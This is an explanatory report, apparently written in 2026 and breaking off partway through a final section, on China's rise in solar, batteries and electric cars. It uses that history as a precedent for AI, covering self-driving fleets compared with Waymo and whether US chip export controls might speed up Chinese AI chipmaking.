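# China's rise in solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles as a precedent for AI

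## How did China come to lead in solar panels, batteries and electric cars?

China makes most of the world's solar panels, electric-car batteries and electric cars. At the start of the century it had a small share of the solar panel market, and the markets for electric cars and their batteries barely existed. Commentators and official reports now cite this rise to support two claims about artificial intelligence. One is that chip controls (US and allied limits on selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them) may speed up China's AI industry by leaving its home market to domestic firms. The other is that China may put AI to use across its economy faster than the United States, even if its AI models are weaker. Both claims rely on an account of how the older industries grew and how much of that growth Chinese policy caused.

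The best-known document in this history is Made in China 2025, a ten-year industrial plan that the central government published in 2015. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025), a staff report for the US Congress, Chinese planners thought the country's manufacturing "large but not strong". They directed state support to ten sectors:

- information technology, including chips
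- machine tools and robots
- aviation and space equipment
- ships and offshore engineering
- railway equipment
- energy-saving and new energy vehicles
- electrical equipment, including solar and wind power
- farm machinery
- new materials
- medicines and medical devices

"New energy vehicle" is China's official category for battery-electric, plug-in hybrid and fuel-cell vehicles.

Most of the numbers are in a companion volume, the "Green Book", which an advisory body issued the same year with over 250 targets. The government calls it non-binding, but the Commission's staff treat it as semi-official because the targets are so specific and a vice premier endorsed them. Many concern world market share or localization, meaning the replacement of foreign products or parts with ones made by domestic firms. For new energy vehicles, the targets were sales of three million Chinese-brand vehicles,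 80% of the home market and domestic control of the whole supply chain.

Made in China 2025 deserves only part of the credit, because the policy began before the plan and outlasted its name. Planners had named solar a strategic sector in the five-year plan for 2001–2005, and support for electric cars dates from 2007. Beijing dropped Made in China 2025 from public discourse in 2018 after foreign criticism but pursued the same aims under other labels, according to *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group for the US Chamber of Commerce. Tax benefits for innovation grew by 28.8% a year between 2018 and 2022.

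### Building the electric-car industry

In 2007 Chinese carmakers were far behind American, German and Japanese firms in combustion engines. The government hoped to leapfrog those firms with electric cars, and to ease energy and pollution problems. According to the Commission's staff, producers got grants, cheap loans, discounted land and electricity, and lax regulation. Buyers got rebates, tax exemptions, trade-in subsidies and fast-tracked registration, which was valuable in cities that ration license plates. Local governments also bought electric buses and taxis and subsidized charging stations. A new carmaker could therefore borrow to build a factory and sell to a city fleet before many private drivers wanted its cars.

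The most aggressive measure was to limit electric-car subsidies to cars with Chinese-made batteries from a "whitelist" of approved suppliers. The Commission dates this rule to 2015–2019, while *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) dates it to 2016–2019. A supplier's ownership mattered more than its location. South Korean and Japanese battery makers had already invested in China, but the government kept foreign firms out of the catalogues that governed subsidies, according to Rhodium Group's *Worlds Apart*. Carmakers shifted their orders to Chinese suppliers, above all CATL, a specialist battery maker, and BYD, which makes both batteries and cars.

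From 2018, another rule required carmakers to make a certain proportion of their output electric. Firms that beat the quota earned credits that they could sell to firms that missed it, so makers of combustion cars paid their electric rivals. According to Rhodium Group, BYD and the American carmaker Tesla were among the winners, and the industry's surplus credits were worth billions.

Tesla got much friendlier treatment than the foreign battery makers. Local governments worked with it to move its supply chain into China and to strengthen local talent, and they took stakes in companies that supplied electric-car makers. A parts firm that had learned to meet Tesla's specifications could then sell to Tesla's Chinese competitors. Battery makers meanwhile moved upstream into lithium and graphite. This vertical integration gave each stage of production a nearby buyer and made the supply chain less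 dependent on imports.

### How solar differed

China's solar industry began as an export business, led by city governments. From 2007 they offered manufacturers tax breaks, cheap land and cash investments. Most customers were abroad, where European price guarantees and US tax credits paid for the panels. China's share of world shipments rose from 1% in 2001 to 21% in 2007, according to pv magazine's *Vulnerable solar markets, and what makes them tick* (2018). This growth came before Beijing offered large subsidies for installing panels at home.

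China built a large home market for solar panels later, partly to rescue its manufacturers. Foreign demand weakened after the 2008 financial crisis, and Beijing began subsidizing installations on a large scale in 2009. In 2011 it added a feed-in tariff, a fixed above-market price for solar power sold to the grid, which it began replacing with competitive auctions in 2018. Solar had no counterpart to the battery whitelist in the early years, since firms that sell mostly abroad gain little from a closed home market. The solar cell was also invented abroad, and Chinese firms adopted it and improved the way factories made it.

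### Where the industries stand in 2026

BYD sold 69,222 new energy vehicles in 2015 and 4,272,145 in 2024, by the Commission's count. Growth has since stalled. Sales for January to November 2026 fell 1.44% from the same months of 2025, to 4,121,914, according to 凤凰网's *比亚迪11月新能源汽车销量50.02万辆，纯电同比增长、插混下降* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures. ChinaTechNews' *BYD November Sales Top 500,000 Vehicles to Hit Yearly High* (2026) reports that overseas sales rose 83.2% over the same period, to 1.68 million. Together, these figures imply that domestic sales fell by around a quarter, from about 3.3 million to roughly 2.4 million.

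Chinese brands held 62% of the world electric-car market in 2024, according to the Commission. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, gives Chinese carmakers 60% for 2025, but the two figures come from different datasets, so the difference is weak evidence of a decline. China's share of production is higher because foreign firms build cars there too. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) puts Chinese output at 16 million electric cars in 2025, nearly 75% of the world total. China also had over 80% of the world's capacity to make battery cells that year, according to ChinaEVHome's *IEA Forecasts Global EV Sales to Rise 15% to 23 Million Units* (2026), which cites the same study.

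China's share of global solar manufacturing was 47% in 2015, the starting point used by the Commission's staff. They also describe the 47% in one place as a share of the domestic market, but both footnotes lead to the same IEA chart, *China's share in global solar PV manufacturing and demand, 2006-2017*, whose title shows that it measures global shares. The shipment series in pv magazine is consistent with this, with China expected to account for about 53% of world shipments in 2017.

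By the end of 2021 China had 79% of the world's capacity for making polysilicon (the raw material for solar panels), 97% for wafers and 85% for cells, according to IEA figures that Olano reported for the news site Canary Media. The Commission's report of November 2025 puts China's share at 80% or more for every stage. Rhodium Group later counted 1.5 terawatts of annual cell manufacturing capacity in China, with another 458 gigawatts under construction.

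### How much did policy cause?

The usual explanation for why early support paid off is the learning curve, the tendency of unit cost to fall by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, described it in 1936 for the labor needed to build airplanes. In symbols:

C(Q) = C₁ × Q^(−b), with L = 1 − 2^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative output, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, C(Q) is the cost of the latest one, and L is the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.322. A tenfold increase in cumulative output then cuts unit cost by about 52%, because 10^(−0.322) is about 0.48.

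Batteries are a good candidate for this kind of learning because a cell factory has hundreds of settings to tune, and tiny impurities ruin the product. Tesla and Panasonic's Nevada plant at first scrapped 80–90% of its output and took years to bring that down to 15%, according to Barwick and colleagues. But falling costs and rising output don't by themselves show that experience lowers costs, because a firm that is efficient for some other reason also sells more and so gains more experience.

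Barwick and colleagues tried to separate the effect of experience from that of a firm's own efficiency. They collected data on electric-car sales, prices and battery suppliers in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020, covering over 95% of world sales. Battery costs are trade secrets, so they inferred them from car prices by estimating how buyers respond to price and what margins carmakers and battery makers took. To find differences in experience that were unrelated to a supplier's own efficiency, they used variation in how much its customers benefited from subsidies, along with the sudden change caused by the Chinese whitelist.

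Their current estimate of the learning rate, in the revised abstract, is 9.2%, up from 7.5% in the first version, of January 2025. At 9.2%, a tenfold increase in output cuts cost by about 27%, and halving the cost takes about seven doublings of output. The rate is well below the textbook 20%, but output grew so fast that learning still lowered costs substantially. Stanford SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary of the revised results, attributes 42% of the fall in battery costs over the period to learning and 34% to industry-wide technical progress. Learning also magnified the effect of subsidies. In the model, buyer subsidies in all the countries together would have raised electric-car sales by 27.9% without learning, and learning alone would have raised them by 95%, while the two combined raised them by 204%.

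Barwick and colleagues find that the whitelist helped Chinese battery makers, but Chinese drivers paid more for their cars, Chinese carmakers lost out before they gained, and other countries lost an estimated $7.64 billion as production moved from efficient Japanese and Korean firms to Chinese firms whose costs were then higher. The same rule introduced five years later would have left China worse off, they find, because its firms had less catching up to do by then. In a separate simulation, Head, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policies for Multi-Stage Production*, find that local content rules in North America quadruple the expansion of battery-cell factories but raise costs enough to undo more than half of the extra electric-car adoption that buyer subsidies without such rules achieve.

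The best evidence on solar comes from comparing cities. In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) found 78 city-level solar subsidies among 358 cities in Chinese regulations; 43 cities had adopted at least one by 2020. They compared each adopting city with a mix of cities that never adopted any, weighted so that both had followed the same path beforehand. Solar patenting rose by 64% in the adopting cities, or 8.4 extra patents a year. Production, revenues, exports and the number of firms also rose, and subsidies for production and innovation had larger effects than subsidies for installing panels.

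But a city can grow by taking business from its neighbors, in which case the country gains nothing. To account for this, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues modeled the whole economy, with cities that compete and learn from one another, and ran the model with and without the subsidies. The subsidies account for about 45% of the rise in solar innovation, 38% of the rise in revenue and half of the fall in prices. Chinese citizens gained $1.65 for each dollar spent on them, before any climate benefit.

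That is a large effect, but half or more of the change had other causes, some of which were also Chinese policy. The estimate covers only city subsidies, because comparing cities cannot show the effect of national policies such as state-bank lending or the national feed-in tariff. The $1.65 figure also depends on the model. The data stop in 2020, as they do for batteries, so neither study covers the glut that followed.

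### The costs

China spent 1.7% of GDP on industrial policy of all kinds in 2019, more than its defense budget, according to the Commission's figures. Much of the money built overcapacity, meaning that factories could make far more than buyers would take at prices that cover costs. This overcapacity had a similar cause to the industries' success. Local officials win promotion partly on local growth, so many cities backed their own firms in the same few industries, then kept weak ones in business through downturns. Boullenois and colleagues describe "profound waste" from duplicated projects.

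Solar is the clearest case of oversupply. Investment in China's clean-technology factories rose from $37 billion in 2018 to $189 billion in 2023 and has since fallen by nearly 70%, according to Rhodium Group. Chinese panel prices fell 60% between 2022 and 2024. China can make 1.5 terawatts of solar cells a year, more than three times what the world installed in 2023. Demand has grown since then, but another 1.3 terawatts of capacity has been announced. Low prices hurt manufacturers and help buyers, so whether the glut counts as a failure depends partly on which group one considers.

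Cars and batteries have followed a similar course. The Commission's staff wrote in late 2025 that most Chinese electric-car and battery companies were unprofitable. Battery-pack prices in China fell another 13% in 2025, according to the energy research firm BloombergNEF. Manufacturers have turned to exports to sell their excess output, and BYD's shift from domestic to foreign sales is part of this trend. In the first half of 2026 China exported almost as many electric cars as in all of 2025, but only about two-thirds of them had sold. The IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* counts more than a million unsold Chinese exports.

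Beijing has tried to stop the price wars with a campaign against "involution", its word for exhausting competition that benefits no one. It required solar firms to fund a larger share of new plants with their own money and tightened efficiency standards. Rhodium Group says the campaign has fizzled out, and the new five-year plan treats solar, batteries and electric cars as a buffer for supply-chain security, which gives officials little reason to close factories.

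### Why the scorecards disagree

The Commission's staff judged that China had broadly met its goals in about half the sectors, including electric vehicles. Boullenois and colleagues used data up to 2023 and rated vehicles "mixed" on every measure.

| Sector | Commission: Green Book goals | Rhodium: import dependence / reliance on foreign firms / technological leadership / competitiveness |
|---|---|---|
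| Railway equipment | Speed goal met, export goal missed | Strong / strong / strong / strong |
| Electrical equipment | Mostly met | Strong / strong / strong / strong |
| Farm machinery | Fell short | Strong / strong / mixed / mixed |
| Ships and offshore engineering | Mostly met | Mixed / mixed / mixed / strong |
| Information technology | Chip goals missed | Mixed / mixed / mixed / mixed |
| New energy vehicles | Met | Mixed / mixed / mixed / mixed |
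| Machine tools and robots | Mostly missed | Mixed / mixed / mixed / weak |
| New materials | Not clearly met | Not rated / weak / weak / mixed |
| Aviation and space | Space met, aviation fell short | Weak / weak / weak / mixed |
| Medicines and medical devices | Medicines met, devices fell short | Weak / weak / mixed / mixed |

For vehicles, most of the disagreement is about what to count. The official sector, "energy-saving and new energy vehicles", includes fuel-efficient combustion cars. Boullenois and colleagues included combustion cars, where foreign firms remain strong. The Commission's staff checked three targets for new energy vehicles alone, and China had easily passed all three. It sold 3.5 million of these vehicles in 2021 against a goal of three million, and its brands held about 91% of the home market in 2024 against a goal of 80%. The measures also differ, and a country can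 meet a sales target while still depending on foreign firms for some parts. There is little dispute about electric cars alone, which Boullenois and colleagues list among the fields where Chinese firms compete worldwide.

Both teams found that Chinese firms advanced fastest in young industries with no entrenched foreign leader and a large home market that the state could help create. They seem to disagree about capital. Boullenois and colleagues count high capital needs among the conditions that favored China, while the Commission's staff list heavy upfront investment among the barriers that held it back, in jet engines for example. The most likely explanation is that state money can pay for factories but cannot so easily buy know-how that a few foreign firms keep to themselves. Solar and battery plants were expensive, but Chinese firms could get the basic technology and learn the rest by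 producing.

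## Is China repeating the pattern in self-driving cars?

Self-driving cars are both manufactured products and AI systems, so they offer some evidence on whether China's strength in making cars also helps it with AI. So far, that strength has helped China lower the cost of self-driving cars and put more of them on the road. It is less clear that it has helped the cars drive better, and the best-documented driving record belongs to Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent, Alphabet.

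"Self-driving" can mean either of two products. Driver assistance steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a human has to watch the road and stays responsible for the car (Level 2). A robotaxi drives itself with no human driver on board (Level 4). Level 3 falls between the two, with the car driving itself in limited conditions and a human taking over on request. Chinese carmakers sell millions of cars with driver assistance, while the country's robotaxi fleets number in the thousands, so whether China leads in self-driving depends heavily on the product.

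### Ministries set the direction, cities issue the permits

Eleven central agencies published a joint strategy for intelligent vehicles in 2020, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology now oversees the field. Beijing is also drafting national rules for high-level autonomous driving, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (The Star, 2026). This Bloomberg report describes robotaxis as a "strategic industry" in which China competes with the United States.

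Cities such as Beijing, Shenzhen, Guangzhou and Wuhan decide which companies may run trials, on which roads, and whether they may charge fares. They also compete to attract the industry. In 2026 Shenzhen amended its rules to explore opening the entire city to robotaxis, and lowered the barriers to entry.

Pony.ai, one of China's three main robotaxi operators, went through the permit stages in Guangzhou over eight years. It launched a service there in 2018 with safety drivers behind the wheel. In 2022 it got a license to run 100 taxis in Nansha, an outlying district, and could charge fares but still needed safety drivers. It got permission to run cars in Nansha without them in 2023. Another license, in April 2026, opened more of the city center. Pony.ai has since joined its two zones into one area of more than 1,000 square kilometers, nearly nine times the size of San Francisco, according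 to its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Passengers there now pay for driverless rides.

Road access helps self-driving car firms in much the same way that city fleet orders helped electric car makers. It gives them somewhere to sell and learn before the product is profitable.

### Three routes to market

Pony.ai, the electronics company Huawei and the carmaker BYD are each trying to make money from self-driving in a different way.

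| Company | What it sells | Human in the car | Main chip in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai | Rides, and robotaxis for partners to run | None needed | Nvidia Orin |
| Huawei | Driving systems for other carmakers | Must supervise | Huawei's own |
| BYD | Its own cars, with driver assistance included | Must supervise | Nvidia Orin or Horizon Robotics' Journey, depending on the version |

Pony.ai has gained the most from cheap manufacturing. The parts for its seventh-generation driving kit cost 70% less than those for the previous one, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026), a Chinese business analysis. Each car now covers its own costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Those costs exclude research, launches in new cities and expansion abroad, and the company had an operating loss of $68.7 million on revenue of $44.6 million in the third quarter of 2026.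 Much of its recent growth came from selling cars to partners who run the service themselves, and 虎嗅网 points out that this revenue will last only if the partners order again.

Huawei sells its system to carmakers such as Seres and Changan. It designs both the software and the processor and also makes AI chips for data centers, so it depends less on American suppliers than the other two.

BYD's approach is the closest to what Chinese firms did with batteries. In February 2025 it said it would fit its God's Eye driver assistance to 21 models at no extra charge, including the Seagull, a small car that then started at 69,800 yuan (under $10,000). The basic version uses cameras and radar, with a modest chip from Nvidia or from Horizon Robotics, a Beijing firm. More expensive versions add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and more powerful Nvidia chips. BYD could do this because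 it builds so many cars and makes so many of their parts itself. It's less clear how much buyers care, since BYD's domestic sales have still fallen in 2026.

Some firms have worked on both products at once, with mixed results. Pony.ai began selling driver assistance to carmakers in 2023 and gave up in 2024, partly because the car models it was meant for never reached mass production. Its rival WeRide has delivered more than 100,000 driver-assistance systems, according to its *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

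None of these routes removes the need for compute, the processing power used to train AI models. Pony.ai trains its software by reinforcement learning, in which the system practices in simulated traffic and adjusts its decisions according to the results. Baidu, the search company behind the Apollo Go robotaxis, is doing something similar with Apollo World, an AI model that simulates roads, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). This training happens in data centers, and making cheap cars doesn't help Chinese companies get the most advanced data center chips, which fall under the US chip controls.

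### How the fleets compare with Waymo's

| Operator | Robotaxis | Latest activity figure | Safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai | 2,768 (September 2026) | Fare revenue up nearly 400% in a year | Insurance costs about 40% of the premium for a human-driven taxi |
| Apollo Go | No recent total | 34 million km in the third quarter of 2026 | "About 10 times" human safety, with no method given |
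| WeRide | Over 2,300 (October 2026) | 21 rides per car per day in China | No crash rate in its latest results |
| Waymo | Over 3,000 (December 2025) | Over 500,000 rides a week | 82% fewer injury crashes than human benchmarks |

The Waymo fleet figure comes from a year-old US recall of 3,067 of its cars, so it is probably too low. The ride figure is from Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

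The activity figures are hard to compare because each company publishes a different measure. Baidu reported 3.1 million rides for the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that the published highlights for the same quarter of 2026 give distance instead of rides.

Distance does allow a rough comparison. Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, and the company later reported more than 270 million through June. It therefore added about 50 million miles, or 80 million kilometers, in one quarter, more than twice the 34 million kilometers Apollo Go drove in the next quarter. The gap in driverless distance could be wider, because Waymo's total covers only five metropolitan areas and only miles with no human driver, while Baidu's figure is for "autonomous" kilometers, which can include test cars with staff on board.

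China has an advantage in vehicle cost, but Waymo also saves money by using Chinese-built vehicles. Baidu said in 2024 that its RT6 robotaxi cost about 204,600 yuan (roughly $28,000), far below most estimates for Waymo's older cars. The Chinese brand Zeekr builds the van for Waymo's newest robotaxi, and Waymo adds its own driving system in the United States.

On safety, the companies differ mainly in what they disclose. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, a difference of 841 crashes. It also reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, but that figure is based on small numbers. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies that Waymo had about three where human drivers would have had 58.

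An outside study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The study used 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 in four cities. Austin was an exception, according to Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Both comparisons mostly cover mapped city streets. Waymo has used human benchmarks for surface streets, so its results are weak evidence about freeways.

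Chinese operators publish much less safety data. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in November 2026 that robotaxis' safety record was about 10 times that of human drivers, but 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026) reports no crash counts or method behind the figure. Pony.ai's insurance premiums may be better evidence, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. The premium per car fell 19% at the last renewal and is now about 40% of the premium for a human-driven taxi, down from about 50% in 2025. But premiums also reflect mileage, repair costs and what the policy covers, so they can't be converted into a crash rate. Chinese robotaxis may be as safe as Waymo's, but there is too little public data to tell.

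### Setbacks in both countries

On March 31, 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped at once in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). A fault in shared software can stop a whole fleet, unlike a bad batch of batteries, which fails one car at a time.

Regulators responded by suspending new licenses across the country. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that no company could add robotaxis to its fleet, start a test or enter another city, so Baidu's failure also held back Pony.ai and WeRide. Cities gradually resumed issuing permits after a national safety review ended in late June. It was at least the second such freeze, as regulators had stopped approvals for several months from late 2024 after Wuhan residents protested that Apollo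 Go would put taxi drivers out of work. The Bamboo Works' *Robotaxis are autonomous taxis* reports that a smaller operator, Hello, also had its service in Zhuzhou suspended after a December 2025 accident that reportedly sent two people to a hospital.

In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a highway in Anhui province, killing three people. Its driver-assistance system had been in control until seconds before the impact. China's industry ministry then told carmakers to stop advertising such systems as "autonomous driving" and tightened its control of software updates. Later that year it drafted mandatory safety standards for driver-assistance systems.

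Waymo's cars have both gotten stuck in place and driven where they should not. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic signals across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and another incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department had already restricted the company after similar incidents in May, and said the corrective steps had not worked. Waymo extended the pause to every market where it offered freeway rides, but kept running on city streets.

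Gioino presents China's response as firmer, and the United States still has no federal safety law for autonomous vehicles. But California published its reasons. By late July, when permits were already resuming, neither Baidu nor the Chinese government had disclosed the cause of the Wuhan outage. The Chinese system can quickly open a city to self-driving cars or halt every operator at once, and outsiders learn little about why.

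### A closed American market and expansion abroad

Chinese operators can't sell to Americans as the early solar firms did. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against connected-car technology from companies with close ties to China or Russia, citing the risk that foreign governments could collect data or control cars remotely. From model year 2027, the rule bans their automated driving software at Level 3 and above, as well as their software for connecting cars to outside networks. A ban on their connectivity hardware follows in model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese control may not sell connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build them there. Like China's battery whitelist, the rule selects suppliers by nationality, regardless of product quality.

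The rule does not apply in other countries, and Chinese operators are expanding in several of them. WeRide offers robotaxi rides in Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Singapore and the Swiss canton of Zurich, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026). It has about 600 robotaxis in the Middle East, roughly a quarter of its fleet. Although it runs many cars in China, more than 90% of its robotaxi revenue comes from abroad. Local partners abroad pay for the cars and run them, while WeRide supplies the technology and remote support. Exports therefore matter to WeRide much as they did to the early solar firms.

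Europe is at an earlier stage. WeRide got a Spanish license in September 2026 and plans to start a commercial service in Madrid with Uber by the end of the year, according to *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026* (Monika, 2026). Apollo Go already runs commercial driverless rides in Dubai, but its London trials still have safety staff on board. It hopes to offer public rides in London in 2027 if regulators agree, according to *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (EconoTimes, 2026).

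Pony.ai opened a service in Zagreb, Croatia, in April 2026 and began driverless trials with invited passengers in September. By the end of October, its cars there had covered just over 200,000 kilometers and completed a few thousand trips. The company's plans are much larger. 杨 (2026) writes in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* that Uber and other partners have committed to more than 4,000 cars, but Pony.ai's own filing describes the 4,000 as still under negotiation.

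## Could chip controls speed up China's AI industry?

The controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, but have also kept those chipmakers from buying the machines they need to serve them. So far the shortage of machines seems to matter more, because Chinese chipmakers in 2026 have more orders for AI chips than they can fill.

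### The controls from 2018 to 2026

The first U.S. restrictions targeted individual companies. In 2018 the United States acted against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment, and in 2020 it stopped Huawei from having its chips made at TSMC, a Taiwanese firm and the world's largest contract chipmaker. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to all of China. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea coordinated their own equipment limits with the United States, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Nvidia designed weaker chips for China, such as the H20, that stayed within the U.S. chip limits.

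The US has since tightened and then loosened its controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The government began reviewing applications one by one in January 2026 and approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

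Beijing then held up imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. A US official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that the first deliveries arrived in August under Chinese import licenses, but most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several big internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

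On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts licensed sales at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25. That is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it works out to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales to China or the count is too high.

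Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which a US rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to limit. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

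### Why the controls might backfire

A Chinese AI company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to use a domestic chip that is slower and harder to program. If it can't buy from Nvidia, it buys from a Chinese supplier, which can use the revenue and the company's bug reports to make a better chip.

The analyst Ben Thompson made a version of this argument in February 2025, in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. His main worry was a war over Taiwan. China has a strong reason not to attack the island as long as it needs TSMC's chips, and the bans weaken that reason by pushing Chinese companies toward SMIC, the state-owned foundry that makes Huawei's chips. The bans also force China to develop an alternative to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

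Thompson proposed letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and letting Huawei manufacture at TSMC again. He would also close loopholes in the limits on chipmaking equipment, which would make it harder for Chinese firms to produce their own chips. He conceded that the plan would "without question, unleash China in terms of AI", and that tighter equipment limits could lead China to develop its own machines.

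The article bases its argument only on the chip industry and does not compare it with solar panels or electric cars. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, discusses solar in *China's Hidden Tech Revolution* (2023), an essay for Foreign Affairs. Wang treats the solar industry as a case of Chinese firms using skill they gained in production to take over an industry that others had invented. In an earlier essay, *China's Sputnik Moment?* (2021), Wang argued that US restrictions were pushing Chinese technology companies to buy from domestic suppliers.

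Batteries offer a closer parallel than solar, because the battery whitelist reserved much of the home market for Chinese suppliers. According to the Commission's staff, Beijing was unwilling to put up similar barriers for chips because China's export factories depended on foreign chips. One can infer that US controls had some of the same effect, by removing Nvidia's best products from a market that Beijing had left open. The staff do not draw this conclusion, and they think the controls probably delayed advanced chipmaking in China.

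Beijing has become more willing to restrict foreign chips itself. In 2026, Chinese officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but wanted them to favor Chinese chips for inference (running finished models), according to a report by The Information cited by AsiaOne. This is a problem for Thompson's plan, because offering better foreign chips cannot restore China's dependence if Beijing turns most of them away. But it only partly tests the plan, because the H200 was not Nvidia's best chip and Huawei did not regain access to TSMC.

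China's home market is also still open to foreign suppliers. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These cards are weaker than the H200 and comply with the controls. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast by analysts that would leave foreign suppliers with about 10%. If Nvidia delivers the cards, that forecast looks unlikely to come true unless the analysts leave such cards out of the count.

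### Chips against the earlier industries

The Commission's staff identified four conditions that explain where Chinese industrial policy met its goals. The last column below is an inference from their account.

| Condition | Where China did well | Chips | Likely effect of US controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers to entry | Ships, where subsidies built scale | High upfront costs and closely held know-how | Raise the barriers |
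| Technology transfer | High-speed rail, where foreign firms had to form joint ventures | Leading firms kept their most advanced production elsewhere | Reduce transfer further |
| Foreign incumbents | Electric cars, a young industry with subsidies for local products | Nvidia and TSMC are far ahead | Weaken Nvidia inside China |
| Reliance on basic research | Solar, where firms improved the manufacturing process | Some gains come from the factory floor, but new machines need deeper research | Unclear |

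Only the condition about incumbents clearly supports the argument that chip controls could backfire. Chinese farmers kept buying John Deere's high-end machines even when the government subsidized Chinese ones, and without the controls, Chinese chip buyers might likewise have stayed with Nvidia. The evidence on technology transfer weighs against the argument, because China caught up fastest where foreign firms shared what they knew, and the controls are meant to prevent that sharing.

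China's record in chips before the 2022 controls was poor. It made 16.6% of the chips it used in 2020, against a goal of 50%. The goal was a weak benchmark, because the Green Book presented it as a projection and two analysts called the assumptions behind it "highly questionable". But China fell far short of it despite heavy spending. State-led investment in chips from 2014 to 2024 exceeded $150 billion, about three times what the United States set aside under its CHIPS Act.

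The 2014 start also means that the controls can't have caused China's chip drive, although they may have sped it up. Some evidence suggests they did. A state fund raised another $47.5 billion in 2024, and the staff expected China to supply about 30% of its own chips by the end of 2025. But much of the growth was in older types of chip. Chinese firms' share of world capacity for these rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023, and most of that period came before the 2022 controls, which target advanced chips. Chinese suppliers met only 9.6% of domestic demand in 2023 for the equipment used to make more advanced 14–20 nanometer chips.

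### Stronger rivals and forbidden machines

In *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview on the ChinaTalk podcast, host Jordan Schneider and Chris McGuire rejected the comparison with solar and electric cars. McGuire had worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, so he was defending a policy he had helped run.

Schneider argued that Chinese firms face stronger competition in chips than they did in electric cars and solar panels. American carmakers did not care much about electric cars, and the United States barely had a solar manufacturing industry, whereas Nvidia and TSMC have much of the world's capital behind them. This argument fits solar better than batteries, where Chinese firms overtook efficient Japanese and Korean rivals.

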